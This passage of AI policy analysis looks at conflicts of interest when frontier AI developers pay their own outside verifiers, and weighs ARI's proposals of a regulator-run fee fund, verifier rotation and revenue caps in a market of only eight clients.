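The check is necessary because developers would pay their own verifiers. FedRAMP's assessors have the same conflict of interest, and the FRONTIER Act would create it for very large developers. Sexton's fear of rubber stamps is reasonable, because a verifier that fails a client may not be hired again. AI companies now voluntarily promote outside evaluators, but the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or drop them.

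ARI would send all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate the verifiers, restrict staff from moving between verifiers and developers, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. The fund would stop a developer from withholding payment over a bad result, but the developer could still choose a more lenient firm next time, since it picks one verifier in both later phases. If testing were a condition of federal contracts, a pass would be worth money to the developer, so the government should assign every verifier.

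The revenue cap would also be hard to meet in such a small market. If no developer could provide more than a quarter of a verifier's income, every verifier would need at least four of the eight potential clients, and a new firm would break the rule with its first client. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which would probably mean a loose cap in the early years, when verifiers depended most on each client.
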